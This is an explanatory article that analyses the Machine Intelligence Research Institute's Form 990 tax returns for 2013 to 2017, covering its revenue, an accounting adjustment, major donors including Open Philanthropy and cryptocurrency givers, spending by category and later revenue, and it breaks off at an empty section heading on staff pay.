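# MIRI's Form 990 tax returns, 2013 to 2017

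## What the returns are and how to read them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making sure that very capable AI systems act as people intend. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Like other US charities of its size, it files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The returns for 2013 to 2017 cover MIRI's turn from public outreach to mathematical research. In the last of those years, its income rose about two and a half times.

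Until 2012 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 a separate organization, Singularity University, announced that it had acquired the Summit, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki. The institute announced its present name on 30 January 2013. By August of that year Singularity University was also running singularity.org, the institute's former web address.

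The legal entity and its taxpayer number, 58-2565917, stayed the same through these changes, so the returns from before and after the rename form one series, with a visible break between 2012 and 2013. Income from program services, the line for fees and sales, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, as one would expect of an organization that had stopped running a conference. Total expenses fell by almost half, from $1,314,099 to $702,093.

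### The form and its public copies

An exempt organization has to file the full Form 990 if its revenue is at least $200,000 or its assets are at least $500,000, as the news organization ProPublica explains on its page for MIRI, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Smaller organizations file a shorter form, and the smallest file only an electronic postcard. MIRI's lowest annual revenue in this period was $1.1 million, so it had to file the full form every year.

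The main form runs to twelve pages. The first page is a summary that shows the previous year's figures beside the current ones. The next pages cover the charity's programs, governance, officers and their pay, revenue, and expenses. The expense statement has a row for each kind of cost and divides each row among program work, management and fundraising. The main form ends with a balance sheet and a short reconciliation of net assets (what the organization owns minus what it owes). Separate schedules give more detail, including one on major donors, whose names the public copies leave out.

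Accountants prepare the return and MIRI's managers check the draft. Snow Bittleston & Co, a firm in Los Gatos, California, prepared the 2014 and 2015 returns. Nate Soares, then executive director, signed the 2014 return on 26 October 2015, and Malo Bourgon, the treasurer, signed the 2015 return on 14 November 2016. A new preparer in Meridian, Idaho, prepared the 2016 return, which is dated 16 November 2017. Readers therefore had to wait ten or eleven months after a year ended for MIRI's official figures. MIRI usually posted fundraising totals on its blog much sooner, with a warning that small corrections often followed.

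There are three convenient ways to read the returns today:

- ProPublica offers a short extract for each year, along with links to the filings.
- The data site Siviq reproduces many more lines. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* covers the 2014 return, and a second Siviq page with the same title covers 2015.
- MIRI posts its own copies. An older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to a return for every year from 2000 to 2022.

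The extract gives totals but little detail. For expenses, ProPublica lists the total, officers' pay, other wages, and professional fundraising fees, which are zero in all five years. In 2015 the two pay lines came to $628,510 out of $1,652,563, and the extract doesn't break down the other 62 percent of spending. It also omits the split between program work and management, the written explanations, and the reconciliation of net assets. For 2013, it also lacks a list of officers with their individual pay. ProPublica warns that its data may not include amended returns.

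The "Gross receipts" figure near the top of the first page can mislead because it includes the full proceeds of any shares sold. In 2014 it was $2,128,774, nearly double the revenue of $1,127,845. The difference, $1,000,929, is what the securities MIRI sold that year had cost it.

The descriptions of program work also deserve some caution. Much of the text in MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016, in a copy posted in 2024, matches MIRI's own blog review of that year almost word for word, so the two are not independent accounts of what the staff did. The numbers also contain mistakes. Income from book sales is $13,476 in the revenue statement and $13,746 in the program description, a negligible difference that apparently arose when someone swapped two digits while filling in the form.

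### Five years of totals

The table gives the main totals from ProPublica. Surplus is revenue minus expenses, which ProPublica labels "net income".

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,020,290 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $180,058 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $6,794 | $2,256,838 |
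| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $594,116 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $3,814,730 | $7,646,931 |

MIRI took in $12.8 million over the five years and spent $7.2 million. Spending rose every year and tripled over the period. Revenue was far less steady, and 2017 alone accounted for 46 percent of the five-year total and about two thirds of the combined surplus. Revenue fell in 2014, mostly because of a swing from gains to losses on investments sold. Gifts fell only slightly that year, which MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) attributes to a single donation of about $525,000 the year before.

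The last column cannot be calculated from the others, because surpluses are not the only thing that changes net assets. MIRI's surpluses from 2013 to 2017 add up to $5.6 million, but its net assets grew by $6.9 million between the end of 2012 and the end of 2017. Part of the $1.3 million difference is ordinary, because the form leaves gains on unsold investments out of revenue and adds them directly to net assets. About half of the difference comes from a change in MIRI's bookkeeping.

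### The accounting change of 2014

MIRI used cash accounting through 2013, recording money when it came in or went out. From 2014 it used accrual accounting, recording income when MIRI earned it or a donor committed it, and costs when MIRI incurred them.

Switching from cash to accrual accounting can leave a gift out of both years' returns. Suppose a donor firmly promises $10,000 in December 2013 and pays in January 2014. The cash-basis return for 2013 omits the gift because the money hasn't arrived, and the accrual-basis return for 2014 omits it because accrual accounting assigns it to 2013. Bills can likewise be counted in both years or in neither. To correct for this, Section 481(a) of the US tax code requires a one-time adjustment equal to the net amount that the change would otherwise omit or count twice.

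For MIRI the adjustment was an increase of $663,840.36, about 37% of the $1,778,189 in net assets it had reported at the end of 2013. In a note to the 2014 return, which Siviq reproduces, MIRI cited an IRS procedure that spreads such an adjustment over four years. MIRI therefore added a quarter of the total, $165,960.09, directly to net assets in 2014, without counting it as revenue.

The balance sheet lists a liability of $497,880 as "deferred revenue", which usually means money a customer has paid for work not yet done. Here the amount exactly equals the remaining three quarters of the adjustment, so MIRI didn't owe it to anyone, and the balance sheet overstates what MIRI owed by that amount. Siviq's automatic scoring, which includes this amount, ranks MIRI's liabilities relative to revenue above those of 76 percent of similar nonprofits that year.

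With these pieces the 2014 figures fit together. Net assets rose by $407,930 on a surplus of only $180,058. The rest came from the first quarter of the adjustment, a $14,316 recovery from a legal settlement, and $47,596 of gains on investments that MIRI still held:

$180,058 + $165,960 + $14,316 + $47,596 = $407,930

In 2015 the adjustment turned a loss into a gain. MIRI had a surplus of $6,794 and recovered another $4,275 from the settlement, but its investments lost $106,310 in value on paper, leaving a combined loss of $95,241. Siviq's copy shows a second instalment of $165,960, which produced the $70,719 increase in net assets on the return. The returns give a better picture of how MIRI fared in 2015 without the instalment, because it reflects money from before 2014.

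Adding back the untaken instalments also gives a better measure of what MIRI had available at the end of each year than the figures in the table. With them included, year-end net assets were about $2.68 million in 2014, $2.59 million in 2015 and $3.27 million in 2016.

The third instalment came in 2016. By the end of that year the deferred amount was down to $165,960, and MIRI also reported $91,555 of unrealized investment gains. Together with the surplus, these items match the rise in net assets to within about $5,000.

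In 2017, net assets grew by $728,842 more than the surplus. The last instalment must account for $165,960 of this, because MIRI's total liabilities at the end of the year were $41,136, too small to still include it. The most likely explanation for the remaining $562,882 is unrealized gains on investments, but this is a guess because ProPublica's extract has no line for them.

It is also unclear what made up the original $663,840. The notes to the 2014 and 2015 returns give the total and the yearly share but no breakdown, which would most naturally appear in the accountants' report on MIRI's 2014 accounts. On the balance sheet, accounts receivable (payments due but not yet received) was blank at the start of 2014, when MIRI was still using cash-basis figures, and $307,971 at the end of the year. The total could therefore plausibly include gifts promised in 2013 and paid later. It could also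 plausibly include gains on investments that the old accounts had carried at cost.

A schedule in the 2014 return provides some further evidence for this. It lists 2013 contributions as $1,617,844, but the return's summary page gives $1,329,419. If the higher figure is a restatement on the accrual basis, late-arriving gifts would explain $288,425 of the adjustment, or a little over two fifths. However, the 2016 return went back to the lower figure for 2013, so this evidence is hard to rely on. ProPublica also uses the lower figure.

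Because of the change, 2013 is the only one of the five years in the table on a cash basis. MIRI cautioned in its review of 2016 that the switch complicates comparisons with earlier years. The $663,840 adjustment belongs to the years before 2014, and spreading it over them could noticeably change the figures for any of them.

### Reviews and audits

Auditors checked the accounts behind two of the five returns, those for 2016 and 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an "Independent Accountant's Review Report" for each year from 2012 to 2015, and an "Independent Auditor's Report" for each year from 2016 on.

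In a review, an outside accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. An audit also tests the records, for instance by comparing entries with bank statements and invoices. A review therefore gives much weaker assurance that the individual entries are right.

MIRI answered on the main form for both 2014 and 2015 that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed its financial statements and that nobody had audited them. The 2014 return can still look as if it was based on audited statements, because MIRI's preparer filled in a schedule section for reconciling the return with the organization's "audited financial statements". Siviq therefore shows a line for that year called "Revenue per Audited Statements", with $1,625,725 in it.

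The $1,625,725 exceeds the revenue on the return by exactly $497,880, the three deferred quarters of the adjustment. If the accountants had counted the whole adjustment as 2014 revenue, the gap would have been $663,840. Perhaps they added the first quarter directly to net assets, as the return does. Either way, the $1,625,725 includes money that belongs to earlier years, so $1,127,845 is the better measure of what MIRI took in during 2014.

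MIRI moved to audits because California requires charities above a certain size to have an independent certified public accountant audit their annual statements. MIRI explained in its review of 2016 that the rule applied to it because it had raised more than $2 million that year. Its revenue had been below that level in each of the previous three years. MIRI ticked the box for an independent audit on its 2016 return.

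## Where the money came from, and the 2017 jump

Donors supplied 96 percent of the $12.8 million that MIRI took in from 2013 to 2017. The table uses ProPublica's figures and separates gifts from gains and losses on assets sold. The last column holds everything else, mainly dividends, interest and book sales.

| Year | Contributions | Gain or loss on assets sold | Other income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
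| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $365,806 | $27,158 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | −$129,329 | $19,618 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $4,040 | $71,203 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $10,247 | $70,944 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $19,165 | $72,281 |

Gifts fell 7 percent in 2014, then grew 28 percent in 2015, 44 percent in 2016, and 157 percent in 2017.

MIRI relied on large donors well before 2017. Its 2016 return includes a test of public support, which counts most donors' gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over five years, or about $152,000 per donor for MIRI. A charity passes if the counted gifts make up at least a third of its support, and MIRI passed with 67 percent. But the amounts above the limit came to $2.35 million, almost a third of what donors gave from 2012 to 2016.

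### The fall in 2014 and the Ripple gift

MIRI's revenue fell by $594,538, or 35 percent, in 2014. The swing from a gain to a loss on asset sales accounts for $495,135 of the drop, and lower gifts account for $91,863. MIRI sold securities that year for $871,600, against a cost of about $1 million.

Those securities may have been a gift from Jed McCaleb, who created the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and the Ripple payment network. In 2013, McCaleb gave MIRI XRP, Ripple's currency, then worth about half a million dollars, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. This is presumably the donation of about $525,000 in MIRI's review of 2014. In a blog post about the gift, MIRI wrote that it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio, and it offered to sell some to its supporters.

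So MIRI meant to sell at least part of the XRP. Charities normally record a donated asset at its market value when they receive it, and they record a loss if they later sell it for less. If MIRI sold the whole gift in 2014, a price drop of about a quarter would explain the entire $129,329 loss. But McCaleb's XRP could have made up at most about half of the assets MIRI sold that year, and the loss could equally have come from the rest. The 2013 gain probably had another source, because MIRI had already made a similar gain of $332,324 in 2012.

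MIRI (2018), in its review of 2017, put McCaleb's gift at 33 percent of contributions in 2013. The gift was $525,000, which is 39 percent of the $1,329,419 on the 2013 return but close to 33 percent of the $1,617,844 that MIRI gave for 2013 on its 2014 return. MIRI's own donation records therefore probably showed about $1.6 million for 2013. If so, gifts fell by more in 2014 than the returns suggest.

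### Open Philanthropy's first grant

MIRI's two largest gifts in 2016 were $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works with the foundation Good Ventures, and $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Recursion Pharmaceuticals who later joined MIRI's board. MIRI's review of the year also lists $93,548 from Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group with roots in professional poker, and $83,309 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Without the two largest gifts, the 2016 total would have been about $1.49 million, slightly below the 2015 total.

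The return's anonymized list of major gifts includes one of exactly $300,000 and one of $532,000. The larger is most likely Open Philanthropy's grant, although it is $32,000 more than the grant amount. The extra may be a second, smaller gift that the payer passed on.

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from "Agent Foundations", a mathematical research program on how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

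The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

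Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI a grant partly because it was uncertain about its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, and hoped that a grant would bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried about MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and about its undiplomatic style, which it thought had put some AI researchers off the subject.

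One of the five results, on "logical induction", was not yet written up, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. No outside academic therefore assessed it, which left an important gap in the review. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work.

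### The second grant

That result became the main reason for a much larger grant in 2017, of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

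Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research program after weighing its advisors' views, and claimed only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One favourable review is thin evidence for a grant of this size, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to any lab on that basis alone. The review mattered because it removed a specific doubt about a grant that already had other arguments in its favour.

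The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had declined to give a year earlier. It was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The first payment equalled 59 percent of what MIRI spent in 2017.

### The donors of 2017

The largest gifts in MIRI's review made up two thirds of the $5,849,500 that it counted for the year.

| Donor | Amount | Share of 2017 total |
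|---|---:|---:|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | 21% |
| Anonymous donor, in Ethereum | about $1,010,000 | 17% |
| Vitalik Buterin, in Ethereum | $764,970 | 13% |
| Christian Calderon, in Bitcoin | $367,575 | 6% |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, in Bitcoin | $295,899 | 5% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about $1,961,000 | 34% |

The anonymous gift came in May and Open Philanthropy's payment in October. Most of the other large gifts came during a December fundraiser, for which MIRI (2017) had set targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave near the end. Smith and the Crowleys, who are professional poker players, had offered to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organizations. MIRI's supporters reached its $300,000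 matching limit within two weeks.

MIRI attributed much of the year's growth to the boom in cryptocurrency prices, and estimated that cryptocurrency made up about 42 percent of contributions. The four gifts marked in the table as Ethereum or Bitcoin alone add up to that share. The actual share could be slightly higher, because MIRI (2018) put cryptocurrency at 66 percent of the December total in its report on the fundraiser. With the gift in May, that would make about $2.66 million, or 46 percent of the year's contributions.

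MIRI calculated that without cryptocurrency it would still have raised about $3.4 million in 2017, 1.5 times the 2016 total. That figure includes the increase in Open Philanthropy's support. Excluding Open Philanthropy's support in both years and cryptocurrency in 2017, contributions rose roughly 20 percent, from about $1.8 million to about $2.1 million. The increase would be a little larger if some of the 2016 gifts were also in cryptocurrency. Increased giving by ordinary donors accounts for only a small part of the jump.

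MIRI also reported that its number of donors grew by 38 percent in 2017, to 745, although the 571 it had reported for 2016 would make the increase 30 percent. The share of money from outside the United States rose from 20 to 42 percent, but would have been 25 percent without the anonymous Ethereum gift.

MIRI seems to have sold the donated cryptocurrency quickly. At the end of 2017 it had $3.7 million in cash and $3.1 million in publicly traded securities, but only $314,985 in "other securities", where cryptocurrency would most likely appear on the balance sheet that Siviq reproduces. Its gain on all assets sold that year was $19,165, which also suggests that it sold most gifts before their prices changed much.

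### One instalment in the return

MIRI's contributions for 2017 cannot include all of Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant. The four large cryptocurrency gifts came to $2.44 million, and adding the full grant would give $6.19 million, more than the $5.85 million on the return. The blog counts only one $1.25 million payment, and the December appeal refers to "next year's $1.25M installment".

The balance sheet also suggests that MIRI did not record the other $2.5 million as promised but unpaid, since that would appear among the amounts donors owed. MIRI reported $219,000 in pledges and grants due at the end of 2017, the same as at the end of each of the two previous years, and $206,927 in other sums due.

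This treatment is a little surprising, because under accrual accounting a charity normally records a firm multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it. It can leave out later payments if they depend on a condition it has not yet met, or if the donor has only signalled an intention to pay. One of these exceptions probably applied to MIRI's grant, but it is not known which, or how the auditors described the later payments in their report on 2017. Had MIRI recorded the whole grant at once, its contributions for 2017 would have been about $8.3 million, and those of the next two years correspondingly lower.

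### The blog and the returns compared

MIRI's blog and its returns agree closely on contributions.

| Year | Blog | Return | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $1,584,114 | −$5 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $2,277,661 | $7,539 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $5,846,451 | $3,049 |

MIRI attributed such gaps to small differences between how it tracked donations internally and the rules for financial statements. The largest gap is a third of one percent. The blog's total for 2016 excludes "in-kind donations", while the return includes $74,954 of noncash gifts. The return's total is still lower, so MIRI probably counted donated securities on its blog and left out only goods and services.

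Because the totals match so well, the blog's list of donors is a reasonable guide to the sources of the contributions reported on the Form 990. The match is weaker evidence about any single gift. For example, Buterin's gift is $763,970 in MIRI's January 2018 post and $764,970 in its later review.

### Reserves

Apart from the accounting adjustment, MIRI's net assets grew by $562,882 more than its surplus in 2017. The difference most likely came from gains on unsold investments. It equals 32 percent of the value of the publicly traded securities MIRI held at the start of the year, though MIRI bought more during the year.

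The 2018 return makes this explanation more plausible. Net assets grew by $788,889 less than the surplus that year, and the return lists exactly that amount as a loss included in the audited accounts but not in the revenue reported on the return. In 2016 the only item of this kind was the change in value of unsold investments. MIRI's holdings could therefore apparently gain or lose several hundred thousand dollars in a year, though the 2017 figure remains unconfirmed.

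Net assets mean more when set against spending. The table uses the adjusted figures, which for 2013 include the whole $663,840.

| End of year | Net assets with adjustment | Years of spending at that year's rate | Years at the next year's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | $2.44 million | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 2014 | $2.68 million | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2015 | $2.59 million | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | $3.27 million | 1.9 | 1.5 |
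| 2017 | $7.65 million | 3.6 | 2.1 |

In its account of its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy put MIRI's reserves at $2.4 to $2.6 million, which fits the adjusted figure of $2.59 million in the table better than the $2.26 million on the 2015 return.

The last column is the more realistic measure for a growing organization. MIRI planned its earlier fundraisers around having a year's spending in reserve, and in 2017 it increased that target to a year and a half. Before the December fundraiser, it expected to enter 2019 with only about nine months' spending in reserve, even after Open Philanthropy's next payment. It entered 2019 with $8.9 million, enough for almost a year and a half at that year's rate of spending, even though it spent far more than it had forecast in both 2018 and 2019.

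In 2016, Nate Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting additional time into fundraising if MIRI could run on $3 to $4 million a year with two years of reserves. By the end of 2017, MIRI had enough for two years at $3.8 million a year. In its December appeal, it suggested that 2017 might be a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider other projects.

### Revenue after 2017

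Revenue stayed near or above the 2017 level for the next three years, although MIRI said in its review that 2017 looked very much like an outlier.

| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $29,612,703 |
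| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $15,242,215 |

The outlier was 2021, when MIRI took in twice as much as in 2013 to 2017 combined. Cryptocurrency wealth was again important. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 heads MIRI's list of its largest contributors, and is not the anonymous donor of 2017. Revenue in 2021 was lower than contributions because MIRI lost $495,133 on assets it sold, as had happened on a smaller scale in 2014.

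Gifts then fell sharply, and MIRI relied largely on its reserves. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, shows less money from donors than from investments, which brought in $894,015. Contributions that year were less than half their 2013 level.

MIRI's income recovered in 2025. Its *Financial Statements* for that year, which its auditors signed in July 2026, show revenue of $4,582,028. The tax returns exclude changes in the value of unsold assets. On that basis, revenue would be about $4.3 million, nearly three times that of 2024. Gifts and grants almost quadrupled to $2.29 million, and book sales and royalties rose from $6,272 to $377,593.

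MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2025 and ended the year with net assets of $12.4 million, enough for about 1.6 years at that rate. Almost all of it was free of donor restrictions. A year earlier, donors had restricted $6.3 million, most of it until a set time had passed.

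## Spending on research, workshops and administration

MIRI's largest expense was salaries. Each return divides these, like every other expense, among program work, management and fundraising. Program work serves the charity's mission, which for MIRI meant research, workshops and outreach. Management includes bookkeeping and insurance.

MIRI chooses which column each cost goes in. When a cost serves more than one purpose, such as an office that researchers and administrators share, MIRI can divide it by any reasonable method.

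| Year | Program | Management | Fundraising | Program share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | $418,511 | $480,755 | $48,521 | 44% |
| 2015 | $979,878 | $655,501 | $17,184 | 59% |
| 2016 | $1,255,511 | $440,092 | $69,133 | 71% |

Finding the shares for 2013 and 2017 would require the full returns. For 2013, the comparison column in Siviq's copy of the 2014 return shows only that $331,086 went to pay and benefits and $371,007 to other expenses.

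### How MIRI divided shared costs

The program shares for 2014 and 2015 are probably too low, because MIRI charged nearly all of its rent and staff benefits to management. In 2015, according to Siviq, it assigned only $2,468 of its $69,204 in rent to program work, and none of its $49,640 in benefits. Yet it assigned 64 percent of salaries to program work, and the staff doing that work presumably used the office and received benefits too. Dividing rent and benefits in the same proportions as salaries would raise the program share from 44 to 50 percent in 2014, and from 59 to 64 percent in 2015.

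However, program expenses for 2014 include $23,071 that MIRI labelled as a returned restricted contribution, which appears to be money it gave back to a donor. Without that amount, the program share would fall to 43 percent.

The fundraising figure for 2015 also looks low. MIRI assigned $12,765 of salaries, or 2 percent, to fundraising in a year when it ran both a summer and a winter fundraiser and took in $1.6 million in gifts. Most of the drop from 2014 came from contractors, whose fundraising work cost $29,653 in 2014 and $2,119 in 2015.

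### Legal fees

MIRI paid $107,971 in legal fees in 2014 and $171,459 in 2015, more than a tenth of its spending in each year. In 2014, legal fees were its largest cost apart from salaries. MIRI charged all of the fees to management. Without them, programs would have made up 50 percent of spending in 2014 and 66 percent in 2015.

Neither return explains what the legal fees were for, and MIRI (2015) does not mention them in its review of 2014. They may be connected to a legal settlement. MIRI recovered only $18,591 from it in those two years, about a fifteenth of the fees, but a dispute can cost far more than it brings in. Routine work, such as contracts or visas for foreign researchers, could also explain part of the fees.

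Lower legal fees may explain part of the one-third fall in management expenses in 2016, but not all of it. Management cost $484,042 in 2015 excluding legal fees, and $440,092 in 2016 including them. Other management costs therefore fell, even though MIRI hired an office manager, a development specialist and a staff writer in 2016. MIRI also had a new tax preparer and its first audit, so it may have started counting more of its shared costs as program expenses. If so, part of the rise in the program share from 59 to 71 percent was a change in bookkeeping.

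### What the workshops cost

MIRI ran workshops to work on research problems with outside mathematicians and computer scientists, and to find people it might hire. Form 990 has no line for workshops, and the closest is "Conferences and meetings".

| Year | Events | Conferences and meetings |
|---|---|---:|
| 2013 | At least one workshop, in December | Not known |
| 2014 | One research workshop | $21,066 |
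| 2015 | Six summer workshops and a three-week fellows program | $309,926 |
| 2016 | Nine workshops, three of them in a month-long colloquium, and a fellows program | Probably under $182,000 |
| 2017 | Three research workshops and a fellows program | Not known |

MIRI held only one workshop in 2014 to give its researchers more time to write up results and recruit. By the time it published its review of the year, its recruiting had produced a pool of about 25 researchers who had confirmed that they were interested in an introductory workshop and could attend one that summer.

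Spending on conferences and meetings rose almost fifteenfold in 2015. The increase made up about half of the growth in program expenses that year and 41 percent of the growth in total spending. Without conference and meeting costs in either year, the program share of total spending would have risen from 43 percent in 2014 to 50 percent in 2015.

This line is only a rough guide to the cost of workshops because it can also include other meetings and fees for attending other organizations' conferences. MIRI's staff presented at five academic events in 2015, and MIRI had planned to co-organize a decision theory conference at Cambridge University that May.

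The line also leaves out some workshop costs. Travel has its own line, which rose from $9,694 to $36,191 in 2015. The salaries of employees who planned or taught at the workshops appear under pay. MIRI hired a contractor, Jesse Galef, to help organize the 2015 summer workshops, and his fees would normally appear under contract services.

Spending on contract services roughly doubled, from $101,495 in 2014 to $201,956 in 2015, and reached $262,799 in 2016. Only part of this counts as a cost of workshops, because MIRI also paid contractors to help run MIRIx, a network of local groups that studied MIRI's research problems. It was also starting to pay productive members of those groups for part-time research.

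A rough calculation suggests that the fellows program was expensive. The one workshop in 2014 cost at most $20,509, the program part of that year's conference line. Six workshops at that price would have cost about $123,000 in 2015, leaving about $181,000 of the program part of the 2015 line for the fellows program, the Cambridge conference and anything else. The 2015 workshops could have been larger or longer than the one in 2014.

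MIRI probably spent no more than about $182,000 on conferences and legal fees combined in 2016, compared with $481,385 in 2015. According to its 2016 return, MIRI spent $663,411 on things other than pay and grants. Subtracting contract services leaves $400,612 for rent, travel, supplies, legal fees, conferences and everything else. In 2015, the items in this group other than conferences and legal fees cost $219,060. The estimate assumes that they cost at least as much in 2016.

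Conference spending therefore probably fell by at least two fifths in 2016, even though MIRI ran more events. Partners may have paid some of the costs. MIRI ran the colloquium jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and also had a partner for the fellows program. MIRI says it "sponsored" the 2015 fellows program, which may mean that MIRI paid for most of it.

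In 2017 MIRI ran fewer workshops but held many internal research retreats and a summer of trials for software engineers. It ran that year's fellows program jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

### From outreach to research

In mid-2012, when MIRI began negotiating the sale of the Singularity Summit, it provisionally decided to cut back its outreach. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it made significant cuts in 2013. It had found little evidence that most of its general talks on controlling superintelligent AI did any good. The exception was its talks at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where its talks led to some donations.

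In the program description of its 2014 return, MIRI wrote that it had again reduced outreach to put more resources into research. In the 2015 description, it wrote that it had chosen to "further deemphasize" outreach. Both returns give a single program total for research and outreach, so they don't show how much money moved from one to the other.

The descriptions of the work support MIRI's account. In 2014 it released 14 technical papers and reports, hired two full-time researchers and hosted eight visiting ones. Its outreach consisted of a short book for general readers, four talks, a launch party for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some interviews. But in its 2014 return MIRI also counted less technical work as research, including 54 interviews with experts on a wide range of topics. Halfway through the year, it gave these interviews lower priority because they seemed to be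 yielding less and less.

MIRI also paid for some outreach only through salaries. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent part of his time writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction meant to teach clear thinking. The book was his private project, but MIRI kept paying his salary while he wrote it. MIRI considered this money well spent because the book had become the most common way for new donors and researchers to discover the organization. The returns include his salary in officer compensation but don't list separately the part that paid for his work on the book.

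MIRI's 2016 return separately lists $1,149,941 for research and $105,570 for outreach. Research made up 92 percent of program expenses and 65 percent of all spending. The scope of the outreach figure is less clear. The return's description of outreach includes the colloquium, the six other workshops and the fellows program, but the 2014 and 2015 returns describe workshops as research, and MIRI's blog lists the 2016 events as research support.

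If the $105,570 covers all of these events, MIRI spent very little on outreach to the general public. MIRI may also have described the events under outreach but charged much of their cost to research. Both explanations are consistent with a small budget for public outreach, but the 2016 figure is a poor basis for comparing outreach spending across years.

The 2015 program description lists $231,338 in program revenue, more than ten times the $21,947 from book sales in the revenue statement. The corresponding figures for 2014 were the same. MIRI did not explain the 2015 difference, which does not affect the expense totals.

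### Grants to other organizations

MIRI spent almost all of its program money on its own work. It made one grant of $20,000 in 2014 and another in 2015, and none in 2013 or 2016.

The 2014 grant went to CFAR, which had the same street address as MIRI. The return gives no purpose, but the grant fits a plan in MIRI's review of 2013 to support groups, such as CFAR, whose outreach also benefited MIRI. The grant could also have been connected with SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers that MIRI co-sponsored in 2014.

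The 2015 grant went to the University of California for research by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI safety. MIRI later planned a larger project with Russell on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction from people. Another Berkeley center awarded $75,000 for this project, but MIRI could not fill the research post in time and the project was cancelled.

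### Spending forecasts for 2017

MIRI's expenses rose 20 percent in 2017, to $2,123,167. The organization had published three forecasts for the year:

| Forecast | Amount | Compared with the return |
|---|---:|---|
| 2016 fundraiser | $2.0–2.2 million | Range includes the actual figure |
| April 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million, most likely $2.25 million | Most likely figure 6% too high |
| December 2017 | About $1.9 million | 11% too low |

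The last forecast was the least accurate, even though MIRI made it in December. MIRI had lowered it because more researchers had left than expected, so the team had grown less than planned. The departures reduced spending, but by less than MIRI thought. In its later review, MIRI called its projections "fairly accurate", which is a reasonable description of the two earlier ones. It did not mention the December figure.

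The same review puts spending for 2017 at "just below $2.1M", at least $23,000 less than on the return. For 2016, MIRI gave its spending as $1.73 million, while the return shows $1,764,736. Both gaps are only 1 or 2 percent, but the blog figure is lower each time, which suggests MIRI's budget left out some costs that belong on the return.

Depreciation is a plausible explanation for the gap. It spreads the cost of long-lasting purchases over several years, so it adds to expenses without a new payment. In 2016 MIRI's accumulated depreciation rose by $29,249, nearly the whole gap for that year. The increase followed about $104,000 of new spending on office improvements and equipment, most of which MIRI had not recorded as an expense by the end of 2016.

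## Pay of officers and research staff

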